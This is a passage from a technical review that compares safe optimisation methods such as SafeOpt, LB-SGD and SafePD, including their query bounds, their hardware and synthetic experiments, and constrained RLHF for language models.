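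The team also shrank the goal in Safety Gym, halving its radius from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER safely improved a policy trained on the larger goal. Policies trained from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, even when a backup kept them safe. A good prior policy therefore reduces the number of trials needed as well as preventing violations.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the budget throughout. It also worked with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently and stay within a positive budget.

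Like ActSafe's image experiments, these tests estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks. The theorem requires the true dynamics to lie within the estimated bounds, which this method does not guarantee. The race car results suggest that the estimates were good enough for that task.

### Fine-tuning language models

A language model can be trained in the same framework, with the prompt as the state, the answer as the action and the model's weights as x. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained one scoring model to predict how helpful people would find an answer and another to predict how harmful it was. The harm score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

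The original goal was a harm score of at most zero for every possible answer. This was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so the constraint limits the average score instead, with an adjustable margin. Harmless answers can therefore offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a score of −2 and one with a score of 10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of zero.

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the model and updating a multiplier. Human evaluators found that Alpaca-7B had become more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. This result concerns the trained model, and the updates do not keep intermediate models within the limit, for the same reason that the four-legged robot left its area. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same constraint and explains that when the expected cost exceeds the threshold, the cost gets more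 weight in the next policy update, so the correction comes after the violation.

Recent methods use similar updates for other limits. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts a multiplier to keep answers within a length budget, and *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes a version that raises its multiplier when accuracy falls too far below that of a reference model. Both react to measured violations, so neither guarantees that every intermediate model meets its limit.

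Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. In the notation used here, they maximise

(expected reward) − λ · max(0, −s(x)).

According to their theorem, the best policy for this objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this guarantee requires λ to be at least 100. In practice, they use a moderate λ without knowing R. The theorem also covers only the optimal policy, not the intermediate models during training. The penalty is zero until the average harm score exceeds the limit, whereas a log barrier penalises the policy before it reaches the limit.

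Pandit and colleagues also found errors in the measured slack. Safe RLHF's cost model gave a harm score of 0.70 to an answer that refused to help with stealing government data, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Their cost model scored the same answer 0.35, on the safe side of its threshold. If the cost model is biased in this way, even an algorithm that keeps every measured slack positive may produce a harmful model or one that refuses too much.

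*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a successor to Safe RLHF that replaces the limit on the average with a stronger, high-confidence safety guarantee for the finished model. But certifying the finished model does not ensure that every model produced during training is safe.

This difference matters less in much of language-model training than on a robot, because a scoring model can evaluate a harmful answer without anyone acting on it. The difference matters more when intermediate models answer real users, or when people have to read and rate the answers, as they did between the rounds of Safe RLHF. The barrier method by Chen and colleagues is designed for such cases.

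## How the theoretical guarantees compare

Both families have proofs of safety and convergence. Most of the published bounds on the number of queries are powers of 1/ε, but they cannot be compared directly, because the proofs rest on different assumptions and ε measures different things in different theorems.

### What the user has to know

Every method needs a safe start with some slack and a valid noise level. If the assumed noise is too low, all the safety margins are too thin. The methods differ in what else they require:

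| Method | Must know | If the value is too optimistic | If it is too cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt | Kernel, norm bound B, and L in the original version | Unsafe settings pass the test | The search may never leave its start |
| LB-SGD | M and L for the objective and every slack | A step or a nearby measurement can cross a limit | Steps get shorter |
| SafePD | L, M, κ and the possible improvement in f | With L too low, the trusted ball can contain unsafe settings | The balls shrink and the search needs more rounds |

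SafeOpt's assumption is the strongest of these. If a function has norm at most B under a Matérn kernel with length-scale l and smoothness ν = 5/2, its Lipschitz constant is at most about 1.3B/l and its smoothness constant is at most 5B/l². So a user who knows B and the kernel also knows valid values of L and M, and could run LB-SGD with them. The reverse doesn't hold, because L and M don't determine the norm.

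Too much caution also hurts SafeOpt more than LB-SGD. Suppose SafeOpt uses the drone's kernel and has one exact measurement, with a slack of 0.6. With B = 2, the Gaussian process certifies gains within about 0.009 of the tried pair. With B = 10, that distance falls to about 0.002, which is less than the 0.007 between neighbouring pairs on the drone's grid. Measuring the same pair again would not help, so the search is stuck. LB-SGD has no grid and can take a smaller step. At the same slack, raising M from 2 to 10 shortens its longest step parallel to the limit from 0.55 to 0.24.

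B is also harder to justify than L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that nobody can currently ensure safety in practice with an algorithm that relies on a numerical norm bound.

### Where the search ends

SafeOpt is guaranteed to find a setting whose value is within ε of the best safely reachable value, even if the objective has many local optima. LB-SGD and SafePD guarantee only an ε-KKT point for non-convex problems, but for convex problems both guarantee a value within ε of the best safe value overall.

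An ε-KKT point can have a poor objective value even without a second local optimum. Suppose f(x) = 0.005x for x between 0 and 100, and the constraints have plenty of slack everywhere. The slope is always below 0.01, so every setting is an ε-KKT point for ε = 0.01, but the values at the two ends differ by 0.5, which is 50 times ε. The definition also depends on the units of x. If one new unit equals ten old ones, the slope becomes 0.05 and the same settings no longer qualify.

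SafeOpt's ε also determines which settings count as reachable. If the only route to a better region has a slack of 0.05, a search with ε = 0.1 can satisfy the theorem without ever reaching that region.

In a convex problem the two endpoints nearly coincide. The safe region has no gaps, so a search with a valid L can reach roughly every setting whose slack exceeds ε + Lh, where h is the grid spacing. The best of these settings is worse than the true optimum by about λ*(ε + Lh), where λ* is the rate at which the optimal value worsens as the required slack increases from zero. SafeOpt's query bound does not improve for convex problems, though, because its proof does not use convexity.

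Some non-convex problems also allow a global guarantee for gradient methods. Chen and colleagues prove one for policies with a property called gradient dominance, which means that a small gradient implies a small loss of reward. In the notation used here, their bound is

(best safe reward) − (current reward) ≤ mη + e(1 + Σ η/s_i(x)) + C‖∇B(x)‖,

where B(x) is the barrier function, C is a constant and e measures how badly the chosen type of policy can represent good behaviour. For softmax policies, which give each action its own adjustable preference, e is zero. Once the barrier gradient is no longer than η, the reward is then within (m + C)η of the best. This is much stronger than an ε-KKT point, but an engineer tuning a physical controller usually has no reason to assume gradient dominance.

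### The published rates

The next table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. κ is the strong convexity constant.

| Method | Feedback | Non-convex | Convex | Strongly convex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt | Values | γ(d)/ε² | No separate bound | No separate bound |
| LB-SGD | Values | d²/ε⁷ | d²/ε⁶ | d²/(κε⁴) |
| LB-SGD | Gradients | 1/ε⁷ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ |
| SafePD, one limit | Gradients | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
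| SafePD, several limits | Gradients | 1/ε⁷ | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε³ |

LB-SGD's bound has high powers of 1/ε mainly because dividing by a small slack requires high accuracy. SafePD's bound for strongly convex objectives hides a factor of about 1/κ². For a merely convex objective, SafePD adds a penalty that makes κ proportional to ε, so the bound grows from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴.

Usmanova and Levy's table lists LB-SGD's strongly convex rate as 1/ε⁵, but their introduction gives 1/ε⁴. The table's figure probably comes from an earlier version of the LB-SGD paper, which listed 1/ε⁵. The version that Usmanova and colleagues published in 2024 proves 1/ε⁴, so when there are several limits, SafePD's advantage in the strongly convex case is one power of ε rather than the two that the table implies.

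SafePD's rates also assume that the machine returns gradients. If it returns only values, each slope must be estimated from measurements within about ε of the current setting when the search is close to a limit. The noise in the estimated gradient then has a standard deviation of about d/ε. Putting this into SafePD's strongly convex bound gives roughly d²/ε⁴, the same as LB-SGD's. This rough calculation suggests that much of SafePD's theoretical lead depends on having gradients.

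### What γ(d) hides

SafeOpt's entry looks the best in the table because γ(d)/ε² seems to grow only as 1/ε². But the information gain γ depends on the number of queries as well as on d. The theorem that Sui and colleagues proved requires T queries, where T is the smallest number that satisfies

T / (β_T² γ_T) ≥ C(|R| + 1)/ε².

C depends on the noise, and |R| is the number of grid settings that a search with exact measurements could reach. Their β is

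β_T² = 2B² + 300 γ_T ln³(T/δ).

For large T, β² is therefore proportional to γ_T, apart from logarithms, and the condition becomes

T/γ_T² ≥ about |R|/ε².

The next step is to find how fast γ_T grows. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, proved that for a Matérn kernel it grows no faster than T^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithms. Substituting this gives

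T/γ_T² ≈ T^((2ν−d)/(2ν+d)),

and solving for T gives

T ≈ (|R|/ε²)^((2ν+d)/(2ν−d)).

The number of queries thus grows as (1/ε)^(2(2ν+d)/(2ν−d)). When d ≥ 2ν, γ_T² grows at least as fast as T. More queries then no longer help satisfy the condition, so this calculation gives no finite bound for small ε.

When SafeOpt appeared in 2015, the available result was even weaker. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) had bounded γ_T by about T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))). The following table shows the resulting powers of 1/ε for ν = 5/2:

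| Parameters d | SafeOpt, 2009 bound on γ | SafeOpt, 2020 bound on γ | Best possible without safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | No finite bound | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 3 | No finite bound | 8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | No finite bound | 18 | 3.6 |
| 5 | No finite bound | No finite bound | 4 |

With four parameters, halving ε multiplies SafeOpt's bound by about 260,000. The drone's kernel has ν = 3/2, so with its two gains the bound scales as (1/ε)^10. A sharper analysis of the information gain can't lower these figures much, because the 2020 bound on γ_T matches a known lower bound up to logarithms.

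The squared exponential kernel has a better theoretical bound. Its γ_T grows only as (ln T)^(d+1), so the bound is 1/ε² times a power of a logarithm. That power can still be large. At T = 10,000, the square of (ln T)^(d+1) is about 600,000 for two parameters and 4 billion for four.

### The grid-size factor

The factor |R| + 1 is included because the safe set may grow by just one setting at a time. For a Matérn kernel, the calculation above also raises this factor to the power (2ν+d)/(2ν−d). With two parameters (d = 2), ν = 5/2 and 10,000 reachable settings, it contributes a factor of about 2 billion.

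A fixed grid keeps the bound finite for any d, because the information gain can't exceed the number of grid points N times a logarithm. The theorem then gives a bound of about N²|R|/ε² queries, or 10¹²/ε² for a grid of 10,000 reachable settings, which is too large to be useful for planning an experiment.

A much cruder method has a better bound than SafeOpt. It measures every certified setting until the average measurement is accurate to within ε/2, uses L to certify the neighbours, and repeats. It covers the same reachable set, is just as safe if L is valid, and needs about |R|/ε² queries, up to a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 settings, a noise level of 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it takes about 116 queries per setting, or 1.2 million in total. The bound in SafeOpt's original theorem is more than 10 trillion queries for the same case.

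SafeOpt is designed to avoid measuring every setting, but its worst-case proof does not account for the measurements it saves by skipping some. The proof therefore does not imply that an engineer should measure every setting 116 times.

Later theorems improve parts of the bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a β without the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm, but their β² still contains γ, and the grid-size factor remains in the bound. With several limits, the information gain is larger because it includes the measurements of every quantity.

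The guarantee for Tokmak and colleagues' method, which samples the noise, has the same grid-size factor. Its β might also grow as fast as the square root of T, in which case β²γ would grow at least as fast as T and the condition might never hold for small ε. They say that finite-time convergence needs a limit on the growth of β, but they do not establish one.

### How much of this is due to safety

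SafeOpt's bound would contain large powers of 1/ε even without the safety requirement. GP-UCB, a standard Bayesian method that ignores safety, has a total shortfall of at most about γ_T√T over T queries for functions of bounded norm. Its average shortfall therefore drops below ε when T/γ_T² ≥ 1/ε², which is SafeOpt's condition without the grid-size factor.

The γ inside β causes the problem, and a method without safety limits can avoid it. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) analyses a method that chooses its queries only by the model's uncertainty, which does not depend on the measured values. The noise therefore cannot influence which points the method queries, and a much smaller β is valid. The number of queries falls to 1/ε^(2+d/ν), up to logarithmic factors. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) shows that no method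 can improve on this exponent for functions of bounded norm. SafeOpt can't choose its queries this way, because the measured values determine which settings count as safe.

Another way to improve the bounds is to assume that the functions are random draws from the Gaussian process. On a finite grid, β then grows only logarithmically, and SafeOpt's power of 1/ε also becomes 2 + d/ν. With four parameters and ν = 5/2, that is 3.6 instead of 18. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) make this assumption in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. They prove that the average shortfall tends to zero for a method that first estimates the safe set and then optimises within it. Under this assumption, however, the safety probability is an average over random functions and may not hold for one particular machine.

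For gradient methods, Usmanova and colleagues estimate the price of safety by comparing LB-SGD with methods that know the limits in advance:

| Problem | Known limits | LB-SGD, unknown limits | Extra factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convex | d²/ε³ | d²/ε⁶ | 1/ε³ |
| Strongly convex | d²/(κε²) | d²/(κε⁴) | 1/ε² |
| Non-convex | d/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁷ | d/ε³ |

The paper's text also gives 1/ε³ for the strongly convex case, but this does not match its table and seems to be left over from the earlier version. In the non-convex case, part of the extra factor comes from weaker feedback. The method with known limits can measure two settings under the same random disturbance, which cancels most of the noise.

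These comparisons combine the difficulty of learning unknown limits with the difficulty of respecting them during the search. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh, 2026) studies only the first. The limits are unknown and noisy, but the queries may break them, and the final answer may exceed them by ε on average. For convex problems, the paper's method needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁶ for LB-SGD.

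Having unknown limits therefore does not necessarily weaken the guarantees much on its own. Some of the remaining difference comes from feedback, since Abronin and colleagues also measure two settings under the same disturbance. The rest could be an unavoidable result of keeping every query safe or a weakness of the barrier method.

There is evidence that noise affects the number of queries more than safety does. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024) considers a convex objective that may change from round to round and a smooth slack that curves downward by at least a fixed amount. In each round, the algorithm receives the exact function values at d + 1 settings. It never breaks the limit, and its total shortfall over T rounds is at most about d√T. For a fixed objective, an average shortfall of ε takes about d²/ε² rounds, or d³/ε² queries.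 So with exact values instead of noisy measurements, a method can keep every query safe while the number of queries grows only as 1/ε², at least for this kind of slack.

### What no method can avoid

In 2024, Usmanova and colleagues wrote that they knew of no lower bound for safe convex black-box optimisation with unknown constraints. A lower bound is the minimum number of queries that any method needs on the hardest problems of a given kind. Without one, we cannot tell whether the 1/ε⁶ query count is inherent to the problem or could be reduced by a better algorithm.

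A simple example gives a weak lower bound. Suppose the goal is to minimise f(x) = x from a safe start at x = 1, and the slack is either x or x − 2ε. In the first case, getting within ε of the optimum requires x ≤ ε. In the second, safety requires x ≥ 2ε. No x satisfies both conditions, so the search must distinguish the two cases.

The two slacks differ by 2ε at every setting, so their slopes are the same and gradients don't help tell them apart. With ε = 0.01 and a noise level of 0.1, distinguishing them with at most a 1% risk of error in either case takes about 540 measurements. Halving ε quadruples this number. The number of queries that any strictly safe method needs on such problems therefore grows as 1/ε², even with exact gradients.

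The argument also works for f(x) = x + x²/2, which is strongly convex. SafePD's bound of 1/ε² for strongly convex problems with one limit therefore has the best possible power of ε, up to logarithmic factors. No other entry in the table of rates clearly has this property.

Abronin and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. Detecting which of m noisy constraints matters takes at least about ln(1 + m)/ε² measurements when each query returns all of them, and about m/ε² when each query returns only one. Strong convexity reduces the number of queries needed for the objective to about d/(κε), but the number of constraint measurements still scales as 1/ε². If the constraints are linear and known exactly, the 1/ε² term disappears. These bounds don't count any extra measurements needed to keep the queries safe.

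For convex problems with values only, the lower bound is somewhat higher. Usmanova and colleagues cite a result by Shamir (2013) that every method needs about d²/ε² queries even when the limits are known. The bound also applies when the limits are unknown, because a user who knew them could simulate the slack measurements and run the same algorithm. LB-SGD's d²/ε⁶ exceeds this bound by a factor of 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 at ε = 0.1.

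For non-convex problems with noisy gradients, Usmanova and colleagues cite a lower bound of 1/ε⁴ for reaching a point with a small gradient when there are no safety limits. This lower bound applies when the number of parameters can grow as ε shrinks, so it may not hold for a small fixed number, such as four. LB-SGD's bound is larger by a factor of 1/ε³, and SafePD's bound for a single safety limit is larger by a factor of 1/ε².

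*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) gives a lower bound on the number of measurements needed to verify the best safe option when the functions are linear. The bound excludes the measurements needed to find that option, and the paper's algorithm does not match it exactly. For the problem SafeOpt addresses, the natural benchmark is the lower bound of 1/ε^(2+d/ν) for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but this bound excludes the extra measurements needed to search safely and ignores that a safe search can't reach some settings.

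### Why the bounds cannot rank the methods

LB-SGD's power for non-convex problems is 7. SafeOpt's power for ν = 5/2 is 4.7 with two parameters, 8 with three and 18 with four. Taken at face value, SafeOpt's guarantee is better with two parameters and worse with three or four.

Better proofs could change the order. If a safe Bayesian method achieved the exponent of 2 + d/ν that is possible without safety, its exponent would stay below 7 for up to 12 parameters. A better analysis of gradient methods could shift the comparison back. The supposed crossover at three parameters therefore reflects the current proofs. The two bounds also guarantee different results, since LB-SGD's is for reaching an ε-KKT point.

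An upper bound guarantees only that a method needs no more than a certain number of queries. A method with a bound of a million may still need fewer queries than one with a bound of a thousand on every problem that arises in practice. To prove that the method with the lower bound is better, someone would have to show that the other needs more than a thousand queries on the same problems, with the same feedback and the same definition of success.

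The constants also make the bounds harder to compare. SafeOpt's bound depends on the size of the reachable grid, and LB-SGD's depends on the guaranteed minimum slack, which can shrink sharply with each additional constraint. At the accuracies engineers usually want, these factors can affect the bounds more than a difference of several powers of ε.

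## What direct experiments show

The most detailed direct comparison is in the paper that introduced LB-SGD, a barrier method. Usmanova and colleagues tested it against SafeOpt and LineBO on three synthetic problems. Queries returned only noisy values, so LB-SGD had to estimate gradients from queries at nearby points.

### A box, a valley and a dip

In the first problem, the algorithms had to minimise

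‖x − c‖² / (4d), with c = (2, …, 2),

while every parameter stayed between −1/√d and 1/√d. The point c lies outside this box, so the best safe setting is the corner nearest to it, where d of the 2d limits are tight at once. With four parameters, each one has to reach 0.5, and the objective falls from 1 at the centre of the box to about 0.56 at the corner. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, and the team averaged ten runs each for two, three and four parameters.

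With four parameters, LB-SGD needed clearly fewer queries than SafeOpt or any of three versions of LineBO. The paper does not claim this advantage for two or three parameters. One version of LineBO changed a single parameter at a time, which suits a box well because four exact line searches would reach the corner. It still needed more queries than LB-SGD, probably because SafeOpt has to expand the safe set gradually along each line.

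The second problem used the Rosenbrock function, a common test function with a long, curved valley. The parameters had to stay within 0.1 of the origin and within 0.2 of the point whose coordinates were all −0.05. With four parameters, LB-SGD did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO.

This problem is easier than it looks because, with up to four parameters, every setting that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the second never restricts the search. The region is also so small that the valley is almost straight inside it. Usmanova and colleagues add that this problem is easier than the box problem for Bayesian methods, because it has fewer limits to model. The four-parameter box has eight limits.

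The third objective was a bell-shaped dip, −exp(−4‖x‖²), with 2, 10 or 20 parameters. The team left out SafeOpt because it is impractical with so many. The limit was

(x − a)ᵀA(x − a) ≤ r²,

which keeps x inside an ellipsoid centred on a. LineBO's trouble with an optimum on the boundary, described earlier, occurred with r = 0.5, where LB-SGD kept improving. LineBO did much better with r = 10, which put the bottom of the dip inside the safe region.

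The change in r moved the optimum off the boundary, but it also raised the slack at the centre of the ellipsoid from 0.25 to 100, which made the limit almost irrelevant. The result therefore shows that LineBO works well when the slack is large, and gives little evidence about how it performs when the optimum lies inside the safe region but close to a limit.

### How safe the searches were

No method broke the limit in the test with r = 10. For the other problems, Usmanova and colleagues plot the tightest constraint value, averaged over ten runs, against the safety threshold. They conclude that LB-SGD keeps its settings safe with high probability.

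An average can hide a violation. If the smallest slack is 0.05 in nine runs and −0.1 in the tenth, the average is 0.035, which looks safe. Even ten runs without a violation are weak evidence, because a method that breaks a limit in 26% of its runs still has a 5% chance of producing them. About 300 clean runs are needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

### Run times

The next table gives the average computing time in seconds on a laptop:

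| Problem | Parameters | LB-SGD | LineBO | SafeOpt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 2 | 0.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Box | 3 | 0.9 | 18 | 114 |
| Box | 4 | 0.8 | 41 | 213 |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 0.3 | 8 | 27 |
| Rosenbrock | 3 | 0.3 | 11 | 45 |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 0.3 | 13 | 63 |
| Dip, r = 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 13 | – |
| Dip, r = 0.5 | 10 | 2.2 | 298 | – |
| Dip, r = 0.5 | 20 | 2.7 | 1,038 | – |

LB-SGD runs much faster, and its runtime hardly grows with the number of parameters. SafeOpt's runtime rose from 4 to 114 seconds, but not only because there were more parameters. The team also switched algorithms, using SafeOpt itself for two parameters and SafeOptSwarm for three and four.

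These savings in computation time matter less when each experiment is slow. SafeOptSwarm took 213 seconds to compute about 200 queries for the four-parameter box problem, or about one second per query. Each drone flight in the earlier experiments took five seconds, plus the time to prepare the next one, so the number of flights matters far more there than the computation time.

### Which way the design tilts the result

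The low noise in the box problem favours LB-SGD. A standard deviation of 0.001 is only about 0.2% of the difference in the objective between the centre and the corner. With four parameters, LB-SGD took two measurements per step, which is far too few to average out larger errors. If the standard deviation were 0.1, LB-SGD would need 10,000 times as many measurements for the same accuracy. More noise would hurt SafeOpt too, but it combines all its past queries and so depends less on the precision of the latest ones. Usmanova and Levy's later tests also suggest that noise matters, since LB-SGD fell behind SafePD when the noise was 0.1.

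LB-SGD also had an advantage in prior knowledge. It takes the smoothness constants M as an input, which anyone can calculate for a synthetic function. The true M is zero for the straight sides of a box, so setting M close to zero in effect gives LB-SGD the information that the limits are straight.

The team did not give SafeOpt the same help. They treated the linearity of the limits as unknown and used a Gaussian (squared exponential) kernel, with which the model has to learn a linear limit piece by piece. With a linear kernel, it could have learned each limit from little more than d + 1 well-spaced queries. The choice of kernel is defensible because an engineer may not know that a limit is linear, but then the team should also have run LB-SGD with a cautious M.

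LB-SGD's clearest win over SafeOpt, with four parameters, was against SafeOptSwarm, a less thorough version of SafeOpt, and this probably also favoured LB-SGD. The result is a fair guide to how the methods a user can run today compare, but it is weak evidence of how many queries SafeOpt's original selection rule needs.

The performance plots, however, favour the Bayesian methods, SafeOpt and LineBO. They show the best objective value found so far for these methods, but the value at the current setting for LB-SGD. SafeOpt often tries poor settings to enlarge the safe set, and a best-so-far curve hides them. LB-SGD's lead on the four-parameter box is therefore more convincing than it would be if the plots treated all methods alike. The constraint plots favour LB-SGD, because they show the closest approach to a limit so far for the Bayesian methods but only the current distance for LB-SGD.

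Usmanova and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they reduced its barrier weight on a different schedule for each problem: by 30% every seven steps on the box, by 30% every five steps on Rosenbrock and by 15% every three steps on the dip. An engineer can't rerun a search on a fragile machine to find the best schedule, so a count of queries should include any used for tuning.

The most important factor may be that the box and the dip each have only one local optimum in the safe region, so a method that follows the slope cannot end up at the wrong one. SafeOpt uses queries to check for better settings elsewhere, but these problems had none. The tests therefore could not reveal the main weakness of LB-SGD, that it may converge to a poor local optimum.

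### A different ranking from the SZO-QQ tests

Guo and colleagues compared their local-model method, SZO-QQ, with LB-SGD, SafeOptSwarm and extremum seeking, which adds small disturbances to the parameters to find the downhill direction. The measurements were free of noise. In their smallest test, the algorithms had to

minimise 0.1x₁² + x₂

from a start at (0.9, 0.9), subject to three limits. The optimum was at (0, 0), where two of the limits meet. No method made an unsafe query.

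The methods ranked differently by number of queries than by computing time. SZO-QQ and SafeOptSwarm needed far fewer queries than LB-SGD. But LB-SGD made the most progress in the first 1.5 seconds of computation, because it used 32,546 function values in that time while SZO-QQ used 21. If each function value required a five-second flight, LB-SGD would need about 45 hours of flying and SZO-QQ less than two minutes.

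SafeOptSwarm made no further progress after 25 queries. It kept testing settings near the boundary, far from the optimum, to enlarge the safe set. It also took 82 seconds to compute its queries, compared with 6 seconds for SZO-QQ.

This result fits with the LB-SGD paper, where the method had a clear lead only with four parameters. The 11-parameter power network fits less well. There, SafeOptSwarm cut the generation cost to 823 in about 100 queries. SZO-QQ has to measure 12 settings to estimate one set of slopes, so 100 queries would give it only about eight rounds.

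However, SafeOptSwarm then got stuck. Guo and colleagues stopped it after 1,000 queries and about nine hours of computation, while SZO-QQ completed 4,800 queries in 280 seconds. SZO-QQ and LB-SGD both reached a cost of 810 after thousands of queries. SafeOptSwarm is the better choice for someone who can run only 100 trials, but it is unsuitable for someone who needs a cost of 810. Guo and colleagues suggest combining the methods by using SafeOptSwarm to find a good starting point for SZO-QQ.

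Guo and colleagues' design is also biased, mostly against LB-SGD. In the two-parameter test, they kept the barrier weight fixed at 0.001, whereas Usmanova and colleagues shrink it during the search. Guo and colleagues found that larger weights made LB-SGD perform worse and smaller ones barely changed its performance, but they do not report results for a shrinking weight.

They may also have used a more cautious step rule than the published one. When they varied the constants, LB-SGD's speed depended more on L than on M. The published rule uses M and the measured slope but not L, so their version may have replaced the measured slope with its worst-case value. That would shorten the steps, especially those parallel to a limit.

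Another problem is that Guo and colleagues chose the constants L = 5 and M = 3 by trial and error, and their comparison does not count any trials used for this. SZO-QQ was at least robust to the choice. With each of nine different pairs of L and M, it took the least computing time to bring the objective below 0.01.

Tuning can change whether a method looks safe. In the SZO-QQ paper, extremum seeking broke the limits on the power network, and most of its later queries were also unsafe. In the SZO-LP paper, Guo and colleagues tested extremum seeking on a version of the same network with more limits, and it stayed within all of them. They explain that its safety depends on the weight of its barrier. The barrier methods in that second test needed more queries than SZO-QQ and SZO-LP, but the test included no Bayesian method.

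### What 110 hardware studies add

Synthetic functions and simulated networks may not resemble the machines that engineers tune. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers or robots directly on hardware. The machines included walking robots, prostheses, combustion engines and particle accelerators. Of these studies, 26 used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and quadrotors.

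The vast majority of experiments tuned fewer than ten parameters, so the most relevant comparisons are those with two to ten. The head-to-head tests cover little of this range. Usmanova and colleagues ran SafeOpt with two to four parameters, and Guo and colleagues ran SafeOptSwarm with two and eleven.

Trials on hardware are costly and noisy, and Stenger and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for these conditions. They cite comparisons on synthetic functions, in machine learning and in robotics in which it needed fewer trials than other black-box optimisers. The earliest hardware application they found, from 2007, tuned a robot's gait and did clearly better than classical hill climbing, which improves a setting by small local changes.

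GLIS and SMGO, two other methods that build a model of the objective, have matched Bayesian optimisation in some tests. Neither uses a Gaussian process, so Bayesian optimisation's usual advantage may come from reusing all the data, which several kinds of model can do.

The review cannot show how often Bayesian optimisation is the best choice. Its authors searched for papers with "Bayesian optimization" in the title or abstract, so a study that successfully tuned a machine with gradient steps alone would not appear. They also note that the field has no standard benchmark for controller tuning, and call their advice on setting up the method a starting point. Only some of the studies involved safe search, and 57 used the plain version of Bayesian optimisation.

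### Why the ordinary case does not settle the safe one

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation saves trials partly because it can jump to any promising setting. A safe version has to certify each setting as safe before trying it, and may need many trials to enlarge the safe set before it can reach a promising one.

Stenger and colleagues recommend beginning an ordinary search with about d + 4 trials, which can be spread across the whole range of settings. A safe search may have only one known safe setting to start from, so its first model covers only a small region around it.

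Ordinary and safe Bayesian optimisation also often use different model settings. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, users usually let the algorithm re-estimate the kernel's length-scale from the data, and recent work has had good results with long length-scales, even for many parameters. With a long length-scale, each trial gives information about a large region. In safe searches, users often fix a short length-scale in advance to avoid overconfidence, so each trial gives information about a smaller region. The good results of ordinary Bayesian optimisation therefore come partly from settings that would be dangerous in a safe search.

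None of this proves that gradient methods do better under safety limits, because the limits slow them down too, especially near a boundary. How much performance each family loses depends on the problem, as LineBO's results on the dip show.

The ordinary comparisons also used different competitors. Those that Stenger and colleagues name include particle swarms and evolutionary search, which spread their trials over many candidate settings. LB-SGD instead takes short steps downhill from one safe setting, so a win over a particle swarm is little evidence of how LB-SGD would perform.

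### What a fair test would look like

Equal prior knowledge is the hardest condition to arrange, because the methods need different constants. One solution is to generate functions from a known kernel with a known norm. SafeOpt would receive the kernel and the norm bound B, and the gradient methods would receive the values of L and M that follow from them.

Those values are often much larger than the true ones, which would handicap the gradient methods. The test should therefore give these methods the true L and M in a second round. If the ranking changes between rounds, the difference comes from the constants rather than the search strategies. A third round could make all the constants too optimistic, to see which methods become unsafe first.

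The problems should vary in the ways that have already changed results:

- **Noise:** at least three levels, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the range of the objective.
- **Parameters:** several values between two and ten, plus a few larger ones.
- **Location of the optimum:** well inside the safe region, close to one limit, on a limit and in a corner.
- **Other optima:** some problems with a single optimum, and some with a better one that a safe search can reach only through a narrow passage.

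All methods should start from the same safe setting. Their developers should tune them on a separate set of functions and make no changes afterwards, so that nobody can adjust a schedule to suit a particular problem. After 30, 100 and 1,000 queries, each method should recommend one setting, and experimenters should record the true objective value there. This avoids comparing one method's best trial with another's latest, and it shows whether a method ranks well because it improves quickly at first or because it reaches a better setting by the end.

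Violation counts should include every query, including the nearby ones that gradient methods use to estimate slopes. The results should cover several hundred runs per method and give the share of runs with at least one violation and the size of the worst violation. They should also list the runs that never left the initial safe set, because these runs are safe but would be left out of an average of successful runs.

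Methods have an advantage on functions drawn from the kernel they use, so the test also needs problems not designed around a Gaussian process. Stenger and colleagues have begun to build TuneControl, a suite of controller-tuning tasks that other researchers can add to. Similar tasks with safety limits and realistic sensor noise would show whether a ranking from synthetic functions carries over to machines.
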